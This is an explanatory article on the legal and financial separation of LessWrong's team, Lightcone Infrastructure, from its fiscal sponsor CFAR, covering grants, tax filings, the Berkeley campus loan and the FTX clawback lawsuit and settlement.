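# How LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure separated from the Center for Applied Rationality

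## LessWrong's place inside CFAR and the 2021 change of name

LessWrong is an internet forum for long essays on reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, and it became the main meeting place of the "rationality community", a loose network of people who want to think more accurately, many of whom worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A Berkeley nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure now runs the site, along with the AI Alignment Forum (a companion site for technical research) and an event campus, Lighthaven. In its early years, the team behind Lightcone was legally part of another charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The team took its new name in October 2021 but stayed inside CFAR for well over a year afterwards.

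CFAR teaches reasoning skills, also in Berkeley. Its founders filed the paperwork for it in July 2011, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. CFAR describes itself as a 501(c)(3) charity with the tax number 45-3100226, so it pays no income tax and its American donors can deduct their gifts. It mainly runs workshops. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,035,000 for CFAR over two years. In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, its staff described the workshops as helping people avoid known cognitive biases and form better mental habits.

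By the middle of the 2010s LessWrong had declined. According to the EA Forum's short history of the site, Yudkowsky had turned to fan fiction around 2013, and Scott Alexander, another leading author, had moved to his own blog. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and overlaps heavily with LessWrong's readership.) Matthew Graves took on reviving the forum in 2015. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), he admitted that he had lacked some of the core skills and never had time to make it his top priority. He credited most of the recent progress to Oliver Habryka, who had joined that year.

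Habryka had studied computer science and mathematics at Berkeley, run the EA Global conferences of 2015 and 2016, and taught at CFAR. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017) lists him and Ben Pace as the full-time staff, with Graves giving part-time support and oversight from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-risk charity. They planned a new codebase, better moderation tools and a way for well-known authors to cross-post from their own blogs. Their initial funding was $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who also helped with the software.

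From the start, CFAR was legally responsible for LessWrong, but the LessWrong team ran it. Habryka told users in 2017 that the site was legally a project of CFAR, which helped with the accounting and let donors claim the tax benefit. According to LessWrong's team page, the team operates legally as part of CFAR but has full autonomy over its internal decisions and the website. MIRI owns the lesswrong.com domain.

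### How fiscal sponsorship works

This arrangement is generally called fiscal sponsorship. NYLPI's *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020), a guide by public-interest lawyers in New York, defines it as a formal agreement under which an existing tax-exempt organisation helps someone raise tax-deductible money for a charitable project, whether or not the project later becomes a tax-exempt organisation itself. Fiscal sponsorship can take more than half a dozen legal forms. According to Magic Cabinet's *What the Heck is Fiscal Sponsorship, Anyway?*, the vast majority of projects use one of two, called Model A and Model C.

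In Model A the project is part of the sponsor. Educopia, a charity that offers both forms of sponsorship, describes a Model A project on its *Fiscal Sponsorship* page for prospective clients as one without a separate legal entity. So donors to the project pay the sponsor, which issues their tax receipts. The sponsor also hires the project's staff, as employees or contractors, and sponsors their work visas where needed. It has ultimate control of the project's assets, is responsible for its debts and legal risks, and usually does its bookkeeping, payroll and tax filings. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide by an employee of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that sells such services, lists these responsibilities.

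The project's leaders normally still run the project, but how much freedom they have depends on the sponsor. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) notes that some sponsors keep significant oversight of activities and restrict spending, while others leave day-to-day operations alone. LessWrong's "full autonomy" puts CFAR at the permissive end. That autonomy does not take the arrangement outside Model A, since a sponsor can delegate decisions and remain legally responsible for them.

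Shared liability is the part of a sponsorship arrangement that affects a growing project most. *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking* (2023), by a writer whose own small project Lightcone had once sponsored, argues that legal risks fall on the whole entity, so each project has a reason to check with the others before doing anything bold. Bad publicity for one project also harms the rest. The post's main example is Effective Ventures, a charity that housed ten well-known effective altruist projects. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the Effective Ventures board ordered one of them, Giving What We Can, to halt a pledge drive. The project's director explained that the board had adopted a cautious rule and had no time to review exceptions. The post concludes that sponsorship suits short projects and new ones, but probably not several large organisations within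 one legal entity.

In return, a sponsor saves a new project the trouble of founding a charity. The same post calls the paperwork time-consuming and expensive, but a commenter said that getting 501(c)(3) status takes about four hours of extra work, plus a wait of several months.

Fiscal sponsors charge a fee, usually a percentage of the project's income. Habryka has put the usual fee at 6–12% of revenue. The Rethink Priorities guide gives 6–10%, sometimes more, and Northeastern University School of Law gives 5–15%. Educopia charges new Model A projects 15%.

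In Model C, by contrast, the project is already its own legal entity but lacks charitable status. The sponsor receives donations earmarked for the project and passes them on as grants, and the project manages its own operations. The sponsor does less, so it charges a lower fee, typically 4–8% according to Magic Cabinet.

Take a gift of $100,000, with Habryka's range for the Model A fee and Magic Cabinet's for Model C:

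| | Model A: project inside the sponsor | Model C: project is a separate entity |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the $100,000 | The sponsor | The sponsor |
| Sponsor's fee | $6,000–$12,000 | $4,000–$8,000 |
| Left for the project | $88,000–$94,000 | $92,000–$96,000 |
| Who holds what is left | The sponsor, in its own accounts | The project's entity, as a grant |
| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project's entity |
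| Who answers for the project's debts | The sponsor | The project's entity |

If the project in the left-hand column were LessWrong, the donor's receipt would carry CFAR's name, and CFAR would report the income on its Form 990, the public return that US charities file each year. CFAR would legally own the $88,000–$94,000 but would have agreed to let LessWrong spend it. These fees are market rates, and CFAR may have charged LessWrong a different fee or none. Sponsors sometimes waive the fee, and Lightcone, which now sponsors a few projects itself, usually does.

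The evidence strongly supports Model A. Habryka and the team page both place LessWrong legally inside CFAR, whereas Model C needs a second entity to receive the grants. Habryka's later description of the move out of CFAR also fits Model A. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a Manifund funding appeal for the new charity, he wrote of the work he had done "with my team at CFAR" and said that many of the staff would move with him while others would contract with the new charity from CFAR. People can only contract out from CFAR if CFAR employs or engages them. The classification is an inference from these statements, and a copy of the agreement between CFAR and the team could refine it.

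LessWrong was not CFAR's only such project. Open Philanthropy recorded in 2016 that CFAR was already the fiscal sponsor of SPARC, a summer programme for talented high-school students. Commenters on the 2023 post pointed out that, in the same circle, AI Impacts was legally part of MIRI, and Open Philanthropy had been legally part of the charity evaluator GiveWell for six years.

### The announcement of October 2021

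On 1 October 2021, Habryka published *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*. He wrote that he had founded the team because he believed a failing website was a key bottleneck for a community that could do a great deal for the long-term future. Four years later, he still thought the website was very important, but no longer thought that maintaining it was enough. He had spent the past year reorganising the team around a larger purpose.

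The team was already doing much of that larger work. It had built grantmaking software for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants that Tallinn largely funds. That software had helped distribute more than $30 million. The team had also helped build and run the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, and had helped with hundreds of in-person meetups and, during the pandemic, dozens of online events. It had recently held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people whose work it thought important for preventing human extinction, and had opened an office in the Bay Area for organisations with similar aims.

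The old name no longer fit the range of the team's work. Inside the team, "the LessWrong team" had come to mean both the whole team and the subgroup that looked after the website. Habryka said he decided to change the name after hearing himself ask in a meeting "what the LessWrong team should set as a top priority for LessWrong". The new name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything it can affect. Habryka liked it as a symbol of how much of the universe a flourishing humanity might reach.

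Under the new structure, Habryka was chief executive. Ruben Bloom led the team for the site, and a second team worked on the "campus", by which Habryka then meant an in-person community in the Bay Area. The purchase of an actual campus came later. Habryka advertised three jobs: a software engineer for LessWrong, a generalist for the campus team, and an engineer and product manager for the grantmaking software. He also invited pitches from anyone who wanted to build a campus for 1,000 people. In the comments, a member of the team described success over the next five to ten years as a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area, with smaller hubs growing in other cities.

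Lightcone planned to pay salaries 30% below industry rates. Habryka expected them to start at $150,000 a year plus healthcare, and gave the example of $315,000 for someone who could earn $450,000 elsewhere. Readers argued over this more than anything else in the post. One objected that an organisation with so much at stake, in a movement that then had plenty of money, should not economise on talent, because few people will accept less pay out of commitment to the mission. The same reader added that the policy in effect pays people less the more they agree with the organisation. Others replied that the discount screens out applicants who come only for the money, and that the salaries were still far above what most nonprofits pay. Habryka clarified that he meant roughly 30% less than the best offer a candidate could get, and conceded that he had not yet worked out how to estimate that offer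 for senior people.

Habryka was setting salary policy, opening positions and redrawing the organisation chart in his own team's name, which fits the autonomy described on the team page. But if Model A is right, the new recruits would have become CFAR employees, and CFAR would have sponsored their visas. Sponsorship mattered to a team that was, by one member's count in the comments, four-fifths non-American.

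Habryka's announcement did not mention CFAR, so it is easy to see why people thought a new organisation had been created. One early commenter called Lightcone "the new org". A moderator said he had put the post on LessWrong's front page because users should know about "this relatively large change in our operating structure", which was accurate if "operating" refers only to how the team worked.

About a month later, during a donation-matching drive, a reader quoted the old sentence about LessWrong being legally part of CFAR and asked whether Lightcone was now independent and, if not, how CFAR would divide a gift between itself and Lightcone. In a reply under the announcement, Habryka said the two were "still the same legal entity". In practice, he said, they were still essentially different organisations with no overlap in management or leadership, except that the same person handled taxes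 and expenses for both. He directed donors to the PayPal link on LessWrong's own donation page, but did not say what would happen to a gift to CFAR that was not earmarked.

The reply shows that the 2021 change was a reorganisation and a change of name, not yet a legal separation. The team had a broader remit, a chief executive and a hiring plan, but no tax number or charitable status of its own. The separate charity, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., came later. CFAR's *Sponsored Projects* page uses the new name for the old arrangement, listing "Lightcone Infrastructure" alongside SPARC as a project that CFAR fiscally sponsors.

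## The steps to a separate charity

Lightcone remained part of CFAR after taking its new name in October 2021. To leave its sponsor, a project needs its own legal entity with 501(c)(3) status. Funders must then pay the new charity instead of the sponsor, and the staff, contracts and assets must move to it. Lightcone had its own corporation by the end of 2022, but two years later most of its staff still worked for CFAR.

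| Step | When Lightcone took it |
|---|---|
| Form a corporation | 2022 |
| Obtain 501(c)(3) status | By November 2024, exact date unknown |
| Start work under the new charity | 2024 |
| Redirect SFF's grants | During 2024 |
| Move the staff | Under way in 2024, with most still at CFAR |
| Add independent board members | January 2025 |
| Transfer the website, its data and the name | No public record found |

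### Incorporation and tax exemption

Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. is a California corporation formed in 2022, according to its Form 990 for 2024, which is available on Siviq, a website that republishes charities' returns. The form gives only the year of formation, and no state record of the exact date has been found.

The corporation had no income or spending in 2023 and held $50 at the start of 2024. Organisations that take in less than $50,000 a year do not have to file a full return, according to the notes to ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, a digest of CFAR's tax filings. They only have to tell the IRS that they still exist. That is probably why Siviq has no earlier return for Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc.

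The IRS granted the charity's tax exemption at some point between 2022 and November 2024. Charity Navigator's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* lists it as a 501(c)(3) organisation in Berkeley with the tax number 92-0861538, but gives no date for the ruling. Habryka told donors "We are a registered 501(c)3" in his November 2024 appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. His undated appeal on Manifund introduced the charity as new. He probably wrote it in 2024, since he mentioned "the past 7-ish years" of work and had joined LessWrong in 2017.

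Lightcone Infrastructure is a different charity from the Lightcone Foundation of Sparks, Nevada (tax number 92-0636259), which may also turn up in a search for the date. Holdings' *Lightcone Foundation* gives the Nevada charity's ruling date as June 2023.

Lightcone was still a CFAR project in June 2023. Answering a prospective donor's questions that month, Habryka wrote that it was "a fiscally sponsored project by the Center for Applied Rationality". The new corporation was at least five months old by then, so Lightcone did not separate from CFAR when the corporation was formed.

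Habryka's answers also show that CFAR charged for its sponsorship. He put Lightcone's spending over the previous year at about $10.5 million, of which $800,000 went on overhead and small projects. That $800,000 included "CFAR fiscal sponsorship" along with part of his own salary, legal expenses, immigration, food and team retreats, so the fee was less than 8% of the year's spending, and probably much less.

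### The change of receiving charity

The best dated evidence of the move is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own list of the grants it has recommended. Each entry names the project and, in a separate column, the receiving charity. These are the entries for general support of LessWrong or Lightcone from 2021 to 2024:

| SFF round | Project | Amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | LessWrong | $1,055,000 | CFAR |
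| 2021, second half | Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 | CFAR |
| 2022, second half | Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,000,000 | CFAR |
| 2023, first half | Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | CFAR |
| 2023, second half | Lightcone Infrastructure | $410,000 | CFAR |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,720,000 | CFAR |
| 2024, main round | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | $513,500 | Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. |

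The project's name changed in the second half of 2021, in line with Habryka's announcement, but the receiving charity stayed the same until 2024. In the 2025 and 2026 rounds every grant to Lightcone goes to Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc.

The list gives no months, so the switch can't be dated more precisely than 2024. The list records recommendations, so the money may have arrived later. Both charities were recommended for grants meant for Lightcone that year. The Initiative Committee, a separate track from SFF's main rounds, recommended the last large grant through CFAR.

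Lightcone's work on one technology involved both charities. The same committee recommended a further $200,000 to Lightcone, again through CFAR, to build prototypes of "flexHEGs", devices in AI chips that would govern how people can use the chips. Meanwhile, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. received $54,060 to organise a two-day workshop on the same technology for about 30 researchers, which it planned for early 2025.

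### Staff and control

The new charity began operating in 2024. In its return for that year, it describes its main programme as "Lightcone Research", which includes running LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. It says these activities were previously a sponsored project of CFAR.

By the end of 2024, only a few of the staff had made the move to the new charity that Habryka announced in his Manifund appeal. Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. had three employees that year. CFAR still employed the other staff, including Habryka, and invoiced the new charity for their time. It charged $3,000 for Habryka, because he had gone without a salary until December.

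CFAR almost certainly paid most of the team's payroll. The Siviq copy of the accounts shows $134,626 for the charity's own employees, $220,439 for research consulting and $65,825 for management services. Even if the last two sums went entirely to CFAR for staff time, the charity spent at most about $421,000 on the team. In June 2023 Habryka had budgeted $1.6 million a year for a core team of nine. His unpaid months and pay cuts among the other staff account for part of the difference.

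Throughout 2024, Habryka was the only voting member of the new charity's board and an employee of CFAR, its former sponsor. The charity's bylaws required the board to review the executive director's pay, but the charity considered this rule inapplicable that year because CFAR employed him. CFAR's conflict-of-interest policy covered Habryka and most of his colleagues because they were CFAR employees. In January 2025 he approved two independent board members, Matthew Gray and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress.

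### What remained in CFAR's accounts

Lightcone had outgrown its sponsor by the time it began to leave. CFAR's spending rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.2 million in 2022. Center for Applied Rationality's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 divides $9,926,185 of programme spending into $8,968,694 and $957,491. It describes two programmes: "Research activities (Lightcone project)", and CFAR's workshops and the research behind them.

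The larger amount almost certainly belongs to Lightcone, which would give it 90% of CFAR's programme spending. The Lightcone entry covers both forums, a research centre, retreats and the expansion into the Rose Garden Inn, which CFAR bought that year. The workshops were a small operation by then and brought in only $27,480 in fees in 2022. Habryka's figure for Lightcone's own spending, $10.5 million, is of similar size to the larger amount, though it covers a slightly later period and includes $3.2 million that he counted as an increase in the value of the property.

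The 2023 payroll was similarly lopsided. According to ProPublica, CFAR paid eight "team leads," including Habryka, Ben Pace and Ruben Bloom, a total of about $1.7 million. Its president, Anna Salamon, received a salary of $23,482.

In 2024 CFAR's income fell from $9.1 million to $6.3 million, while its spending rose from $9.4 million to about $10.1 million (per Impala's *Center for Applied Rationality*). Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. took in $1.6 million that year and spent $0.8 million. These figures are consistent with the project's donors having started to give to Lightcone while CFAR still paid most of the project's bills. They do not prove this, because CFAR's other income may also have fallen.

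CFAR also continued to describe Lightcone's work as its own. Its 2024 mission statement, reproduced in Lucido Data's *Center for Applied Rationality*, still includes "physical research centres, and online research fora". Longterm Wiki's summary of CFAR, which includes its 2024 finances, names a "Lightcone Project" that hosts LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Both charities therefore appear to have counted the two forums among their activities in the same year. That is possible if CFAR employed most of the people who ran them and Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. paid some of the costs.

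There appears to be no public breakdown of CFAR's 2024 spending by programme. If the workshops still cost roughly $1 million, as they did in 2022, Lightcone spent most of the remaining $9 million.

### The website, its data and the name

MIRI owns the domain lesswrong.com, so CFAR did not have to transfer it. No public record shows whether or when CFAR transferred the software, the database of posts and user accounts, or the hosting contracts to Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc.

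The new charity's balance sheet does not settle the question, because a website that a team has built itself often has no value in the accounts. At the end of 2024 the balance sheet listed only $648,048 in cash and $144,403 owed to the charity. The charity did spend $44,266 on information technology that year. In June 2023 Habryka had expected to need about $100,000 a year for hosting, licences and similar costs, so CFAR may still have been paying part of the bill.

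The history of the name is also incomplete. CFAR's 2022 return called Lightcone a "project brand" when a corporation with that name already existed or was about to be formed. Habryka controlled the corporation and led the project, so the two sides had little reason to dispute the name and may never have signed a formal transfer.

### Reasons for leaving and remaining ties

Neither CFAR nor Habryka appears to have published a reason for the separation. The Manifund appeal mentions the new charity in a brief note but gives no reason for it. Shared liability would have been a good reason, since a lawsuit or debt arising from Lightcone could have ended CFAR's much smaller workshops too, but it is a guess whether this influenced either side.

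The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who sits on CFAR's board, disclosed his conflicts of interest in a recommendation that Lightcone reprinted in December 2025. He wrote that CFAR "used to be the umbrella organization for Lightcone and still has some lingering ties". He did not list the ties, but the tax returns show some possible ones. CFAR's return for 2022 and Lightcone's for 2024 list the same Telegraph Avenue address and telephone number. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg signed both as finance lead, the first in March 2024 and the second in June 2025, so the shared bookkeeping of 2021 had continued.

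### Lightcone as a sponsor

Lightcone hosted other people's projects before it had its own charity. In 2022 SFF recommended $25,000 for Elizabeth Van Nostrand "c/o Lightcone", with CFAR as the receiving charity, so Lightcone, itself a sponsored project, was in effect hosting another one.

Once Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. could receive grants, it took over CFAR's role. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $170,000 grant through Lightcone to the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a research group founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Lightcone's 2024 tax return lists a $170,000 research grant to an organisation in Europe, almost certainly the same money. This arrangement resembles Model C sponsorship. The Initiative received its 2025 grant directly.

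In its 2025 round, SFF recommended about $1.2 million in total for four other projects that named Lightcone as their receiving charity. They were AI Lab Watch, which assesses the safety practices of AI companies, Missing Measures, and the work of two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and David Lorell. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, also moved to Lightcone from another sponsor that year.

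Habryka wrote in December 2025 that Lightcone charged its sponsored projects no fee and gave them access to its accounting systems. Lightcone had received about $1 million for the projects during the year. He estimated the free service was worth $60,000 to $120,000 and called it "an easy win", but had no plans to expand it.

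## The Berkeley campus, its loan and the FTX claim

The campus was harder to move out of CFAR than the staff or the grants, because CFAR had a $20 million loan on it and, from May 2024, faced a lawsuit from the bankrupt exchange FTX. A mortgage lender keeps its claim on a building until the borrower repays. Loan agreements also commonly let the lender demand the whole balance if the property changes hands, so a sponsor usually needs the lender's consent to transfer it. Even with that consent, a court can reverse a transfer that puts a charity's main asset out of reach of its other creditors.

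### The purchase and the loan

Lightcone began working on physical spaces in mid-2021. According to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, LessWrong's users had said in interviews that they most needed collaborators and good feedback, which new website features could do little to provide. The team ran an office in downtown Berkeley for a year or two, then bought the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel on Telegraph Avenue.

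The legal buyer was Lightcone Rose Garden LLC. It completed the purchase on or about 4 November 2022, according to a complaint later filed by FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects what FTX owned or is owed and uses it to repay creditors. Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Jaan Tallinn, lent $16.5 million for the purchase and $3.5 million for repairs and renovation, a total of $20 million.

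Slimrock secured its loan with a deed of trust and an assignment of rents. Under a deed of trust, the borrower owns and uses the property, but a trustee can sell it for the lender if the borrower defaults. The lender takes what it is owed from the sale, and anything left over goes to other creditors and the owner. The assignment of rents also gives Slimrock a claim on the campus's rental income.

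The interest is about $1 million a year, or 5% of the loan. A LessWrong post of June 2026 describes the loan as interest-only, meaning the yearly payments do not reduce the $20 million owed. Habryka listed the $1 million as interest in his 2023 budget and called it interest again in 2025, though some critics have suggested that the payments are instalments on an interest-free loan.

### The effect on CFAR's accounts

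The purchase made CFAR about six times larger on paper. In its return for 2022, the Center for Applied Rationality reported these totals:

| | Start of 2022 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $4,444,483 | $26,094,460 |
| Liabilities | $1,198,574 | $21,363,207 |
| Net assets | $3,245,909 | $4,731,253 |

Property made up $21,392,436, or 82%, of the assets at the end of the year. Almost all of the debt was a single liability of $20,881,980, which must be mainly the Slimrock loan. That is about $880,000 more than Slimrock lent, and eight weeks of unpaid interest would account for only about $150,000 of the difference.

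Before depreciation, CFAR valued its property at $21.7 million, $5.2 million more than the price of the inn. Early renovation work probably accounts for much of the difference. The total may also include a neighbouring property, worth around $1 million, that Habryka says Lightcone owns.

### Who owns the campus

CFAR owned the campus at the end of 2022, almost certainly through Lightcone Rose Garden LLC. In its tax return, CFAR stated that it had acquired the inn and reported the building and the debt as its own. US tax law normally treats an LLC with a single owner as part of that owner, so CFAR would have reported them this way if it owned the whole company. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024), a news article on the lawsuit, also names CFAR as the LLC's owner, although it says elsewhere that Lightcone Infrastructure owns the property. However, CFAR's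 return has no Schedule R, the form on which charities are supposed to list such companies.

The campus had not passed to Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. by the end of 2024. The new charity's balance sheet came to only about $792,000, and it would have been much larger if the charity had owned the building, directly or through an LLC.

The campus's ownership since then is less certain. In December 2025 Habryka divided Lightcone's finances between "Lighthaven LLC" and "Lightcone Nonprofit". According to the LessWrong post of June 2026, Lighthaven LLC owns the property and Lightcone Infrastructure owns the LLC. If that is right, CFAR gave up the campus in 2025 or early 2026. But the post is weak evidence of a legal transfer, because people often use "Lightcone Infrastructure" for the whole team, whichever charity is involved. It is also unclear whether Lighthaven LLC is a new company or Lightcone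 Rose Garden LLC under a new name.

Even a search of the county's property records might not settle the question. If CFAR transferred the LLC instead of the building, the LLC would still hold the title and there would be no new deed. The new charity's 2025 tax return would be a better test, since it should include the campus and the loan if the charity owned the LLC by the end of that year.

Habryka has described the ownership differently. Asked whether the FTX lawsuit endangered the campus, he replied that one of Tallinn's companies owned "100% of the equity in Lighthaven", though the details were "a bit messy". Taken literally, this conflicts with the records. The FTX estate described Slimrock as the lender and the LLC as the buyer, and CFAR reported the campus as its own asset. In December 2025, Habryka wrote that Lightcone would start selling Lighthaven if it didn't raise enough money,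 which would normally be the owner's decision.

The remark makes more sense as a loose description of who would get the money from a sale. In 2023 Habryka valued the renovated campus at $20 million, the same amount as the loan. A sale at that price would repay Slimrock and leave nothing for the owner or FTX. So he had good reason to think the campus was fairly safe from the lawsuit, but that does not make Tallinn's company its legal owner.

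### The FTX lawsuit

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a week after the LLC bought the inn. On 13 May 2024 its estate sued the new charity, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., which was in its first year of operation. The other defendants were CFAR, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and the FTX Foundation, FTX's charitable arm. The suit (number 24-50066) is part of the main FTX bankruptcy in Delaware (number 22-11068), and its docket appears in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

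The estate wanted $4.9 million back. Protos divides this into a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later wire transfers worth $2.9 million. Those transfers almost certainly include the $1 million deposit for the inn and the $1.5 million October grant that the article also mentions, although it describes the deposit as additional. The estate described the deposit as two payments and the October grant as ten. It listed two other payment dates, 8 July and 20 September, and one transfer on each would bring the total to 14. If so, those two transfers were worth about $400,000 together.

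| Date in 2022 | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Grant to CFAR | $2,000,000 |
| 8 July and 20 September | Two transfers (amount inferred) | $400,000 |
| 13 July and 18 August | Deposit for the inn | $1,000,000 |
| 3 October | Grant for general support of Lightcone | $1,500,000 |
| | **Total** | **$4,900,000** |

The estate relied on section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets it reverse certain transfers from the two years before a bankruptcy. It can do so if the bankrupt company meant to defraud its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. A company that donates money usually gets nothing of equivalent value, so a charity may have to repay a donation even if it accepted the money in good faith and has already spent it.

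Section 548 applies only to the bankrupt company's own property, which gave CFAR a possible defence for some of the money. The October grant came from an account of the FTX Foundation, which was a defendant in the suit and not one of the bankrupt companies bringing it. The Delaware Bankruptcy Court's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Dismiss* covers a similar case, in which another recipient, Goodly, argued that the FTX estate had no claim to its grants because they came from an FTX entity that was not in bankruptcy. The estate disagreed. This defence would not have worked for the deposit on the inn, because that money came from North Dimension Inc., one of the companies suing CFAR.

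In June 2024, the estate and the defendants agreed to give the defendants more time to respond. Habryka gave the fullest account of the defendants' side in his public comments.

Habryka denied that any FTX money had gone into buying the campus. The estate called the $1 million deposit a loan that CFAR or Lightcone should have repaid once the main financing was in place, and said it had no record of repayment. Habryka replied that the escrow company, which held the deposit during the sale, was due to return it to FTX almost exactly when FTX collapsed. His contacts at FTX had gone, and the escrow company could not reach North Dimension. He told the news site SFGate that he thought the escrow company still had the money and that Lightcone had never held any of it.

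His denial is plausible for the purchase itself, since Slimrock's loan covered the full price. FTX money is harder to rule out in the renovation. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* puts the cost of work on the building at about $6 million, $2.5 million more than the loan provided for. Habryka put the extra cost in 2023 at about $3 million and said the money had come largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy. But he also described that year's spending as "heavily supported by FTX". General-support grants can free other money for a building even if they never pay for it directly.

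Leaving out the deposit, the FTX grants to CFAR came to $3.9 million. If CFAR recorded them all in 2022, they made up about a third of the $11.1 million in contributions it reported for that year.

By the time the fraud at FTX was clear, Habryka said, Lightcone had spent the money or committed it in contracts. It had run out of funds by early 2023 and was in deficit until about the third quarter. He asked his two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF gave a grant without saying whether any of it was for that purpose. By comparison, Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed Giving What We Can, paid FTX's estate as much as it had received from the company in 2022.

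The estate also complained that CFAR had ignored its letters for months in 2023 and replied only after the estate asked the court in October to order disclosure. Habryka admitted leaving some of them unanswered. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed advised him to wait. He later thought this advice was "kind of a mistake".

Habryka also argued that bankruptcy law is too hard on charities. A 1998 law protects some donations by individuals, and he thought Congress should have protected donations by companies and foundations too. Another commenter replied that this would not have helped in a case like FTX's, because the law gives no protection if the donor intended to defraud creditors. The commenter also pointed out that a charity gets some use out of a donation, while the victims of the fraud get nothing.

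If the estate had won in full, CFAR could have gone bankrupt, even though much of the disputed money was for Lightcone. The estate wanted $4.9 million, which was more than CFAR's net assets at the end of 2022. Slimrock had first claim on the campus, so CFAR would have had to find most of the money elsewhere. Moving projects to a new charity could not remove this risk, because CFAR had received the money and the new charity was also a defendant.

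### The settlement and the withheld grants

The parties settled the case some time between July 2024 and December 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Corp. and its main client, Tallinn, provided $1.7 million towards the settlement. The full amount is uncertain, but if all of that money went to the estate, FTX's creditors recovered at least 35% of the claim.

Habryka called the $1.7 million a virtual "advance" on future donations. Tallinn expects to recover $1.29 million of it by paying only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone, rather than through cash repayments. SFF would have to recommend $2.58 million in total for him to recover that amount. The other $410,000 may have been a gift, or Tallinn may already have recovered it.

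The arrangement also halved SFF's contribution to Lightcone's fundraiser in December 2025. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match on donations of up to $2.6 million, worth up to $650,000. With half withheld, the match became 12.5%, or up to $325,000. The other $325,000 would count towards the $1.29 million.

That alone would still leave $965,000 to recover. But Habryka wrote that if the fundraiser met its full target, Lightcone would be very close to receiving SFF's grants in full again. So Tallinn must already have withheld most of that $965,000 from other grants, unless Habryka was counting on further recommendations.

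### The postponed interest payment

Lightcone also fell behind on the campus loan and had to make two interest payments of $1 million in 2025. In his December 2025 appeal, Habryka gave two different accounts of which payment was late. He wrote in the main text that Lightcone had put off its 2024 payment until 2025, but in a footnote that it had put off a payment "from 2023 to 2024" because of the disruption from FTX's collapse.

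The main text is probably right. In November 2024, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* projected spending of about $3 million over the next 12 months and about $2 million a year after that. The extra $1 million fits a late payment due in 2025. The footnote also supports this date, since it says Lightcone was trying to raise $3 million in that appeal to cover both interest payments. Habryka may have got the year wrong in the footnote, or Lightcone may have delayed its 2023 payment until 2024 and then stayed a year behind.

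The 2024 appeal raised just over $2 million, which was not enough for both payments. Lightcone considered borrowing against the neighbouring property, but commercial lenders offered poor rates. Extra grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 made borrowing unnecessary. SFF's grants come largely from Tallinn, so some of his donations probably went back to his own company as interest.

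## Lightcone's funding and its appeals to donors

Lightcone now depends mainly on private donors. In 2022 it relied on FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF, but FTX has since gone bankrupt and Open Philanthropy no longer funds Lightcone. SFF still recommends grants to it, but Tallinn withholds half of the money because of the FTX settlement. Lightcone has made three public appeals since June 2023. In the most recent, Habryka expected to close the organisation if it raised less than $1.4 million.

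### The institutional money and its withdrawal

Lightcone's institutional funding peaked in 2022. FTX gave CFAR $3.9 million in grants that year, much of it for Lightcone, and SFF recommended $1 million. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants in September totalling $4.5 million over two years, though the wiki's own source check on that entry failed, so the figure is uncertain. The grants came from Open Philanthropy's programme for building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The wiki also lists a $3 million grant in October 2023.

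SFF's support did not shrink, as its general-support recommendations more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. The losses came from FTX and Open Philanthropy.

Habryka believes that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has "some kind of blacklist" that covers Lightcone. He attributes this to its funders' political and reputational concerns. In one comment he attributed it to the political preferences of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

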